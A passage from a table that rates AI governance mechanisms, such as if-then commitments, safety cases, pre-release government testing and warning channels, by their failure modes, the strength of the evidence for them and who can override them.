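| If-then commitments and risk thresholds | Misses | Mixed, with one clear success and several weakened promises | The developer, by rewriting its policy |
| Safety cases | Misses from unexamined assumptions | Weak, mostly practitioners' opinions from other industries, with the tests of understanding untried | Executives or the board, unless a regulator requires a case |
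| Jailbreak severity scale | False alarms and misses | None yet beyond worked examples | Developers and governments, which can ignore the level |
| Capability-based planning | Misses in crises that nobody predicted | Weak for AI, with one small pilot and long use elsewhere | Ministers, by not funding it |
| Embedded evaluators | Misses, and readings that favour the developer | Moderate for finding mistakes, weak for changing decisions | The developer, which grants the access |
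| Government testing before release | Misses | Weak, with few published results | Developers while testing is voluntary, and the White House |
| Waiting period | Misses in a company's own research | None yet | Anthropic, until a law applies |
| Warning channels | Misses, and false alarms between states | Moderate between developers, none yet for the US–China hotline | The sender, by staying silent |
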